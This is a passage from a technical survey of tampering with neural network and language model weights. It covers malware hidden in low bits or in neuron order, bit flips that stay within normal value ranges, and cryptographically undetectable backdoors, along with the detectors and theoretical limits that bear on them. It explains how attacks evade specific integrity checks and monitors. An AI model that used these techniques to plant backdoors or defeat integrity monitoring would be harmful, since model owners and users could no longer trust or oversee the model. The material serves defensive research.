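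The test can also raise a false alarm when the lowest bits hold a fragile watermark, which affects the counts in the same way as hidden malware. It is likely to miss data that takes up few weights or is hidden by a method that preserves the counts. Methods for hiding data in images have also been developed to evade detection. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) explains that overwriting the lowest bits of pixels is invisible to people but changes the natural distribution of the bits, which software can detect. *An Efficient Light-weight LSB steganography with Deep learning Steganalysis* (2022) cites a later method that hides data in pairs of pixels and resists the chi-square test.

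### Published results on hidden data

Most research on hiding data in networks uses floating-point weights because they have many spare bits. In *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*, Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023) overwrote the low bits of models trained to sort malware into ten families. In every model, they could replace more than half the bits of each weight before accuracy fell. The largest capacity was 44.74 MB, in the image classifier InceptionV3. They also describe an earlier experiment that hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB AlexNet. This lowered accuracy by about 1%, and no antivirus program in the test detected the malware. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) concludes that any model with many bits per weight has a large hiding capacity.

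In *MEASER*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) hid 12 malware samples in four open language models, using their own method and five earlier ones. They scanned the files with the antivirus service VirusTotal and three scanners used for model files. None of the four tools detected any of the malware, even when it was hidden with the simplest method. The tools search for patterns found in known malware and suspicious code, and data split across the bits of millions of weights doesn't match those patterns.

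Tan and colleagues also tried a detector designed for weights, which Gilkarov and Dubin published in 2024 to find X-LSB attacks. These attacks overwrite the X least significant bits of each weight. The detector didn't find MEASER's hidden data, even when MEASER used the lowest bit position available. MEASER differs a lot from X-LSB attacks because it spreads each hidden bit over several weights and uses only weights with large magnitudes. Tan and colleagues add that extracting the detector's features from billions of weights takes too much computation.

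This result is weak evidence about steganalysis in general. It is reported in a few sentences of a paper that promotes the attack, and the paper doesn't give the false-alarm rate, the number of trials or the weight format. The result also doesn't show how well the detector finds the X-LSB attacks it was designed for.

For integer weights, Tan and colleagues measured how many bits they could change before the model got worse. Quality dropped sharply when the changes reached the fourth-lowest bit in 8-bit models and the second-lowest bit in 4-bit models. A payload can therefore use three of every eight bits (37.5% of the model's size) or one of every four (25%) before the sharp drop. They call payloads of this size "virtually undetectable", but their stealth score measures only the loss of accuracy and fluency. A payload that replaces the lowest bit of every weight in a 4-bit model would make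 the two values in each pair about equally common, and the chi-square test should find it easily. A small payload confined to the largest weights would be much harder to find, because few weights have those values.

Quantisation removes most of the spare bits in floating-point weights, along with any simple payloads hidden in them. When Tan and colleagues converted Llama-2-7B to 8 bits, 48% of the bits hidden by the X-LSB method came out wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing, but the payload hidden by MEASER survived without errors. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes removing hidden data by setting the lowest bit of every weight to zero. The data is lost if the step size is at least as coarse as the one used to hide it. An inspector can do this without knowing whether anything was hidden, though it changes the network slightly. Neither quantising nor zeroing bits restores weights that an attacker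 has changed for another purpose.

### Comparing one output with a stored one

Because every layer passes its errors on to the next, a network's output might reveal changes too small to detect by counting bits, such as ten flips in a layer of a million weights. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs a language model on a fixed test input before releasing each answer. It compares the output of the last layer before the model picks a token with a copy stored when the weights were sound, and raises an alarm if there is any difference. The stored data takes up less than 1 KB.

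They flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten models. Longer test inputs caught more of the flips:

| Length of test input | Phi-4-mini, 8-bit integer | Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit floating point | Llama 2 13B, 16-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 34.8% | 8.05% | 24.3% |
| 10 tokens | 96.7% | 68.4% | 67.0% |
| 40 tokens | 99.6% | 88.2% | 81.0% |
| 200 tokens | 99.8% | 97.1% | 91.1% |
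| 1,000 tokens | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of more than 94% for single flips. That matches the ten-model average of 94.7% at 200 tokens, but five of the models are below 94%. The integer model did best, probably because flipping even the lowest bit changes an integer weight by a full step, while flipping the lowest bits of a floating-point weight hardly changes it. Only one of the ten models used integers, so the difference may also come from the model itself. At 200 tokens, the check added 1.4% to the running time of the integer model and between 1.0% and 7.7% across all ten.

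Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits, where their effect disappears when the processor rounds intermediate results. Tahmasivand and colleagues found that these flips had no meaningful effect on how well the models predict text, and they call them safe. They also tested two published attacks that make a model ignore its safety training, with 5 to 25 flips each, and detected all of them in Llama 3.2 3B.

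These attacks weren't designed to evade the check. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) object that an attacker could exploit a single fixed input, which may not activate all of the model's neurons. An attacker who knows the input could look for flips that change the model's output only on other inputs. Keeping the input secret makes this harder. The check has a related weakness with mixture-of-experts models, where a flip in an expert that the test input never reaches can't change the output.

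LM-Fix still needs a trusted record. A SHA-256 digest is shorter, at 32 bytes, and catches every flip, including those in the lowest bits. But running the model is quick on a GPU and tests more than the weights. A flip in a scale factor, a bias or the program code can also change the output, as can an error in the processor's cache. However, the test only works if an untampered model gives identical results every time. A different GPU or software version may add floating-point numbers in another order and round them differently, which would raise a false alarm until the owner records a new output.

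### Locating damage without a clean model

BitFlipScope has a mode for operators who have only the damaged model. It relies on the structure of transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer consists of blocks, and each block adds a correction $F_i$ to its input $h_i$. Karamat and colleagues multiply this correction by a factor $\alpha$:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha F_i(h_i).$$

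The method changes $\alpha$, which is normally 1, to each of eight values between 0.6 and 1.4, one block at a time, and measures the change in loss on test questions with known answers. If a block contains a damaging flip, strengthening the block's correction makes the answers worse and weakening it makes them better. In an intact block, small changes to $\alpha$ have little effect.

The method adds up the absolute changes in loss for each block. It then scores each block by how far its total lies from the median total, scaled by the median of these distances so that one damaged block can't distort the comparison. A block that scores more than about 6 counts as damaged. The method uses the questions as its reference in place of the original weights, and the healthy blocks to estimate normal behaviour.

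Karamat and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 3B, with 8-bit weights, and on Llama 3.1 8B. They put a single damaging bit flip into one of four blocks in each model, and the method identified the right block all eight times. It locates the flip only to within a block, which can hold tens of millions of weights. Switching off the affected block's correction raised the 3B model's accuracy on MMLU from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the flip.

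The tests used flips chosen for maximum damage. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so a model that scores 3.2% does far worse than guessing, and its operator would already know something was wrong. The experiments show that the method can locate severe damage, but they don't include flips with small effects. A backdoor that leaves ordinary answers intact would give the method almost nothing to measure.

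The evidence on false alarms is also limited to one clean model, in which no block crossed the threshold. Blocks at different depths naturally differ in how strongly they affect the loss, so a clean model with one unusually sensitive block could fail the test.

### Monitoring the values inside the network

BARE-AI monitors the network's activations. Counters built into the chip would record statistics for each layer, such as the mean, variance, entropy and share of values near zero, and a small classifier would use them to decide whether the network has been attacked. The design needs stored statistics from clean runs and a classifier trained on both clean and attacked runs, so somebody must have had the original network at some point.

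Rahaman and colleagues report the following results:

| Test | Detection accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One random flip, image classifiers | 91.3% | 4.2% |
| Eight random flips, image classifiers | 97.4% | 2.9% |
| Exponent flips, 32-bit weights | 95–98% | 2–3% |
| Mantissa flips, 32-bit weights | 70–75% | 10–15% |

The classifier missed 15% to 20% of the mantissa flips. These results don't fit well with the first row. A 32-bit weight has 23 mantissa bits, so most random flips should hit the mantissa. Weighting the best figure for each group of bits by the number of bits in the group gives an accuracy of about 81% for random flips, ten points below the reported 91.3%. Perhaps the random flips weren't spread evenly over the bits, or the weights were stored in another format.

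For 8-bit integer weights, detection accuracy was 95.4% to 96.9% on three image classifiers and 80.6% to 95% on two small language models, where it varied by model and task. The paper doesn't report the integer results by bit position. Low-bit flips are probably the hardest to detect here too, because they change the activations least.

At a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, a device that checks once a minute would average 60 false alarms a day. Unusual inputs could cause more, because they also shift the activations. Rahaman and colleagues leave the effect of such harmless shifts to future work.

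The detection rates come from software that imitates the counters on an ordinary GPU and feeds a combination of three large classifiers. The circuit that Rahaman and colleagues designed uses a much smaller neural network with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons. They estimate that the circuit adds less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to inference time, but they don't report how many attacks this smaller network detects.

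## Changes that bit statistics cannot see

More careful statistics would improve some of the tests in the previous section but would still miss some changes. A few flipped bits can be indistinguishable from the natural variation in a large network, and rearranging the weights can leave every count unchanged. An attacker who knows the test can also make only changes that pass it. Without a record of the original weights, even the best possible test has a minimum error rate, which depends on how much tampered weights differ from untouched ones.

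### Ten flips among millions of weights

Suppose an inspector counts the 1s in the top bit plane of a network with 11.7 million weights, about the size of ResNet-18. If each top bit is 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the count is

$$\sqrt{n \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac{\sqrt{11{,}700{,}000}}{2} \approx 1{,}710 .$$

Ten flips from 1 to 0 lower the count of 1s by ten, or 0.006 standard deviations. If the inspector raises an alarm whenever the count is more than three standard deviations below its expected value, an untouched network triggers the alarm 0.135% of the time and a network with ten flips triggers it 0.138% of the time.

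An attack must flip about 5,100 bits, all in the same direction, to move the count by three standard deviations. The test would still miss half of such attacks, because chance variation pushes the count back above the threshold half the time. The miss rate falls to one in a thousand at about 10,400 flips. Flips in opposite directions cancel, so an attack that balances them does not change the count.

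Both assumptions make the inspector's task easier. The top bits of a real layer are not evenly split, because a weight of zero has a top bit of 0. In a layer centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 steps, about 2% of the weights are zero and the rest divide evenly between positive and negative, so only 49% of the top bits are 1s. If the whole network looked like this, an inspector who expected 50% would overestimate the number of 1s by about 117,000, or 68 standard deviations, and would raise a false alarm. The inspector can use the figure of 1,710 only if they know the expected share of 1s to within about 0.015 percentage points.

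The weights may not be independent either. Image classifiers often use filters with nine weights in a 3 × 3 square. In the extreme case where all nine always had the same sign, the standard deviation would triple, and so would the number of flips needed.

More local tests do better. The test in the previous section compares each weight's top bit with the bit below it, and the two rarely differ in small weights. With the same spread of 20 steps, they differ in about 16,400 of the 11.7 million weights, with a standard deviation of only 128. About 380 top-bit flips in small weights would therefore shift the count by three standard deviations.

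Counting the top bits in small groups also helps if the flips are close together. In a group of 512 weights, 34 flips in one direction shift the count by three standard deviations. But a network of this size has about 22,900 such groups, and about 30 unaltered groups would cross that threshold by chance, so the inspector has to set a higher one.

Ten flips can be easy to find if a layer has a gap in its values. Suppose one extreme weight sets the scale factor and the others have a standard deviation of 10 steps. Almost none of the others has a magnitude above 63, so a weight that jumps from 5 to −123 stands out.

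### Rearranged weights

Many statistics, including histograms, bit-plane counts, means, entropies and the chi-square test for hidden data, depend only on how often each value occurs. Swapping two unequal weights in a layer therefore leaves them all unchanged.

Suppose a neuron multiplies its two inputs, 2 and 1, by weights of 85 and −43. The sum is 170 − 43 = 127. If the two weights are swapped, the sum becomes −86 + 85 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron's output falls from 127 to 0, but the layer still contains the same weight values. The codes for 85 and −43 differ only in the top bit, so an attacker could swap them with two bit flips, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 0. Most swaps take more flips. For example, exchanging 85 and −1 takes eight.

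No threshold can detect the swap, because the test gives the same result before and after it. A separate histogram for each channel would reveal a swap between two channels, but not one within a channel. To find a swap within a channel, the inspector needs a statistic that depends on position and a reason to expect a particular arrangement.

The neurons in a hidden layer usually have no required order. Reordering them, and reordering the next layer's weights to match, leaves the network's function unchanged. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) uses this freedom to hide data in the order of a model's rows and columns. Its method, PermaNet, moves weights without changing their values.

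A layer with $n$ distinct neurons has $n!$ possible orders, so the choice of order can store

$$\lfloor \log_2 n! \rfloor \text{ bits.}$$

Three neurons have six orders, enough for two bits. Each of the 32 blocks in the language model Mistral 7B has 14,336 hidden neurons that can be reordered, enough for 177,267 bits, or about 22 KB. The capacity of a whole model depends mainly on how many such layers it has:

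| Model | Data that fits in the order |
|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 173 KB |
| Mistral 7B | 714 KB |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.8 MB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.8 MB |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16.7 MB |

GPT-OSS 20B can hold nearly four times as much hidden data as Mistral 7B because it is a mixture of experts, and the neurons in each of its 768 experts can be ordered separately. These capacities are small compared with those of low-bit methods. Mistral 7B's 714 KB is about 0.01% of the model's size at 8 bits per weight, whereas overwriting three bits of every weight gives 37.5%. But Wood and Stringer note that the smaller malware samples used in earlier research would fit in every model they considered.

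Wood and Stringer filled Mistral 7B to capacity with an image file and recovered it without errors. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at 98.7% of positions. The differences come from rounding, because adding floating-point numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums. When they repeated the comparison on TinyLlama with 32-bit arithmetic, the most likely token matched at every position.

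Their tests used floating-point models. In a fixed-point network, the rearrangement should be even less visible, since the sum of a list of integers doesn't depend on their order. However, each neuron's scale factor has to move with it. This is difficult in formats that share one factor among 32 neighbouring weights, because moving a weight to another block changes its scale. Quantising a model after data has been hidden in it destroys the data, although Wood and Stringer think a future version of the method might survive this.

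Shuffling the neurons again at random erases the message without changing the network's function, and this works even if the message hasn't been detected. In the test on Mistral 7B, the image could not be recovered afterwards. The shuffled model needs a new digest, since nearly all its weights have moved.

### Attacks that stay within the normal range

Rearrangement defeats a whole family of tests. An attacker can also target a particular test, such as a check that every weight lies between the smallest and largest values normally found in its layer. Three papers describe attacks that keep every altered weight within that range, so the weights would pass the check even if the inspector had a record of the original limits.

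*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) looked for single bit flips that ruin a language model. It tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU and on SST-2, a test of telling positive from negative statements, giving 14 cases per number format. An attack succeeded if accuracy fell below the level of guessing. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) applied the same range limit to the subtler goal of making a model give chosen false answers to two questions. Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024), in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, call their version Weight-Stealth and tested it on two classifiers of handwritten digits.

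| Attack | Weight format | Bits flipped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBFA | 16-bit floating point | 1 | Success in 14 of 14 cases |
| SBFA | 8-bit model, integer weights only | 1 | Success in 11 of 14 cases |
| SBFA | 8-bit model, including the parts left in floating point | 1 | Success in 14 of 14 cases |
| TFL | 16-bit floating point | 3 to 14 | Both false answers in 3 of 3 models |
| TFL | 8-bit model | 4 to 13 | Both false answers in 3 of 3 models |
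| Weight-Stealth | 32-bit floating point | 1 | No measurable loss of accuracy |
| Weight-Stealth | 32-bit floating point | 70 | 84% and 86% of accuracy lost |

Integer weights were somewhat harder to attack. In the three cases where one flip was not enough, SBFA needed three, five and seven flips. These models also had fewer fatal bits. Guo and colleagues tried the 100 most promising flips in each case. In the 16-bit models, between 7 and 62 of them were enough on their own, compared with one or two in most of the 8-bit cases.

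The range limit protects fixed-point weights very little. As the first section showed, when the largest weight sets the scale factor, no flip can move a weight more than one step outside the layer's range. Almost every flip therefore passes a range check, whether or not the attacker tries to evade it. In floating point, the limit rules out the most damaging exponent flips. Levy and colleagues destroyed over 80% of each classifier's accuracy with one flip when they ignored the limit, but needed about 70 flips to do so within it. SBFA succeeded with one flip within the limit, so the number of flips needed varies greatly between networks and search methods.

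A weight can also stay within its layer's range and still be an outlier, like the one that went from 5 to −123 in the previous section. Guo and colleagues describe SBFA's altered weights as remaining within the layer's normal distribution, but the attack only checks them against the layer's minimum and maximum. None of the three papers reports running a statistical detector on the altered networks.

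Most of the models that SBFA attacked scored close to zero, so anyone who used one would notice. TFL's changes are harder to notice from the outputs. After four flips, an 8-bit Qwen3-8B answered a targeted question by naming William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States. It also gave a false answer about the highest mountain, but still solved 81% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The main results don't include scores from before the attack, so the size of the side effects is unclear. Less plausible answers took more flips. In the 16-bit version of the model, two invented answers with no connection to the questions needed 32 flips, compared with four for the plausible pair.

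TFL's 8-bit results need some caution because the flips may not have been in integer weights. The attacks in the table changed only the model's last layer, which the quantisation software normally leaves in floating point, and Guo and colleagues don't say whether they changed this setting. When they excluded the last layer, the attack on Qwen3-8B took 17 flips in the 8-bit model and five in the 16-bit one.

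A defender could replace the range check with a more detailed statistic, such as a histogram for each channel. An attacker who knows the statistic can add it as a condition in the search for flips. Each condition leaves fewer usable flips and may make some attacks impossible, especially on real memory, where the attacker can flip only some bits. But more detailed statistics can't guarantee detection, because some harmful changes may still meet all the conditions.

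### A bound on every test

How well any test can do depends on how much tampered weights differ from untouched ones. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that an untouched network has the complete set of weights $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that a tampered one does. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)| = \max_A \big( Q(A) - P(A) \big),$$

where $A$ can be any collection of possible weight files. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never produce the same file. The histogram distance in the previous section used the same formula, but for the values of single weights.

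Any test amounts to a list $A$ of the files that set off its alarm. Its false-alarm rate is $\alpha = P(A)$ and its miss rate is $\beta = 1 - Q(A)$. Adding them gives

$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \big( Q(A) - P(A) \big) \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) .$$

Suppose the three neurons from above are equally likely to be in any of their six orders in an untouched layer, and a hidden two-bit message puts them in one of four of those orders, again with equal probability. The distance between the two distributions is 1/3, so the two error rates add up to at least 2/3. An inspector does best by raising an alarm at any of those four orders, which catches every message but also flags two thirds of the untouched layers.

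Total variation is often hard to calculate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is often easier, and Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P \,\|\, Q)} .$$

If the divergence is 0.02 nats (the unit when using the natural logarithm), the distance is at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, and the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 0.9. A test with a false-alarm rate of 1% then misses at least 89% of tampered networks. Raising an alarm at random 1% of the time would miss 99%, so the best possible test improves on chance by at most 10 percentage points.

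The bound also confirms the result for ten flips among 11.7 million weights. Shifting a bell curve by $d$ standard deviations gives a divergence of $d^2/2$, which is about 0.000017 nats for $d = 0.006$. Any test that uses only the number of 1s in the top plane therefore has error rates that add up to at least 0.997.

However, small traces can add up. If an attacker tampers with 50 layers independently and each contributes 0.02 nats, the total is 1 nat, and the lower bound falls to 0.29. With 100 such layers, the bound from Pinsker's inequality falls to 0, so it no longer rules anything out.

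The bound is hard to apply, mainly because nobody knows $P$ for trained networks. Training produces a few example networks, not the probability of each possible set of weights. The bound therefore can't give a minimum error rate for a real bit-flip attack. Not knowing $P$ also makes the inspector's task harder, because the best test depends on it.

### When hidden data counts as secure

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a definition of secure hidden communication based on the same divergence. It compares innocent objects, called covers, with objects that contain a message. As Wood and Stringer restate it, a scheme is $\varepsilon$-secure if

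$$D(P_{\text{cover}} \,\|\, P_{\text{message}}) \le \varepsilon$$

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. By Pinsker's inequality, an observer of a scheme with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ nats faces the same minimum of 0.9 for the two error rates combined.

Wood and Stringer apply the definition to data hidden in the order of neurons. They know of no order that training favours, so they treat all $n!$ orders of the $n$ neurons in an untouched layer as equally likely. This assumption is reasonable if the neurons start with independent random weights and training treats them all alike.

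The scheme's security then depends on the reference order that the recipient uses to read the message. If the rule for this order is public, the inspector can work out which orders a message could have produced. Some orders correspond to no message, such as two of the six possible orders of three neurons. An untouched layer can have one of these orders, so the divergence is infinite, and Wood and Stringer call the scheme perfectly insecure.

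That label is weak evidence about a single layer. A message can always reach more than half of the orders, so the distance is below 1/2 and the inspector's error rates add up to more than 1/2. The evidence is much stronger when a message fills many layers. The capacity formula implies that messages can reach only about 50.2% of the orders in each of Mistral 7B's 32 hidden layers. The chance that an untouched model has a reachable order in all 32 is less than one in a billion, so an inspector who knew the rule could identify a model with every hidden layer filled with great confidence.

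A secret key prevents this, because an inspector without the key can't tell which orders are reachable. The protection depends on a search of all the keys being infeasible, since an inspector with unlimited computing time could try each one and look for a meaningful message. Wood and Stringer call the keyed scheme perfectly secure under Cachin's definition, which is, strictly speaking, too strong.

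### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor can be hidden from anyone with realistic computing power, which is the level of protection cryptographers usually settle for. They consider a customer who pays somebody else to train a classifier. The trainer keeps a secret key and returns a classifier that works normally. With the key, the trainer can switch the classifier's answer by slightly changing any input. In their example, a bank's loan classifier would approve any application after a small adjustment to the applicant's details.

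A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size. The paper proves two versions, which differ in what the inspector can see.

A trainer can use digital signatures to put a backdoor into any classifier. For an inspector who lacks the key and can only submit inputs and read the answers, finding even one input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree is as hard as forging a signature. This version does not guarantee the same difficulty for an inspector who can read the weights.

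The stronger version allows the inspector to read all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. One kind uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer's weights are random and only the later weights are trained. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data but replaces the random numbers with specially constructed ones. An efficient test that could detect the substitution would also solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe are infeasible. A similar result holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer if sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard.

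These hardness assumptions are widely accepted but unproven. The stronger result also doesn't cover deep networks or language models trained in the usual way, and it doesn't show that the total variation distance is small. The two kinds of network may differ a great deal, but finding the difference would take too long.

Converting the weights to 8 bits wouldn't help the inspector. If an efficient test could tell backdoored networks from clean ones after rounding, the inspector could distinguish the original networks by rounding their weights and running that test, which the theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor still works after rounding.

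Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that backdoors installed by data poisoning can't have such protection. In a poisoning attack, the network learns the rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor only through the labels of training examples, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from those examples. A defender with the full model and as many labelled examples could run the same training and recover the rule too.

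Kaneko's result doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose trainer tampers with random numbers instead of labels. It also concerns recovering the trigger rule rather than detecting a backdoor, and the defender still has to obtain examples of triggers. It is no reassurance about changes to stored bits, because an attacker who writes to the weights directly doesn't depend on labels.

### Comparing the same changes with a trusted copy

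All these limits apply to an inspector who has no trusted copy and must judge which weights look normal. An inspector with a trusted copy accepts only the recorded weights, so $P$ gives probability 1 to a single file, and $Q$ covers only files that differ from it in at least one bit. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is then 1, so the bound allows both error rates to be zero. An XOR comparison achieves this by raising an alarm at any 1 in the difference mask.

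Ten flips leave ten 1s in the mask, however many weights the network has. Swapping 85 and −43 leaves two, and a single flip by SBFA leaves one even though the new value is within the normal range. Wood and Stringer acknowledge that an inspector with the original model could easily detect their rearrangement by comparing the weights directly. This would also reveal that somebody had replaced an honest network with one of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoored ones. But if the network already had the backdoor when the owner recorded its weights, the comparison would show no difference.
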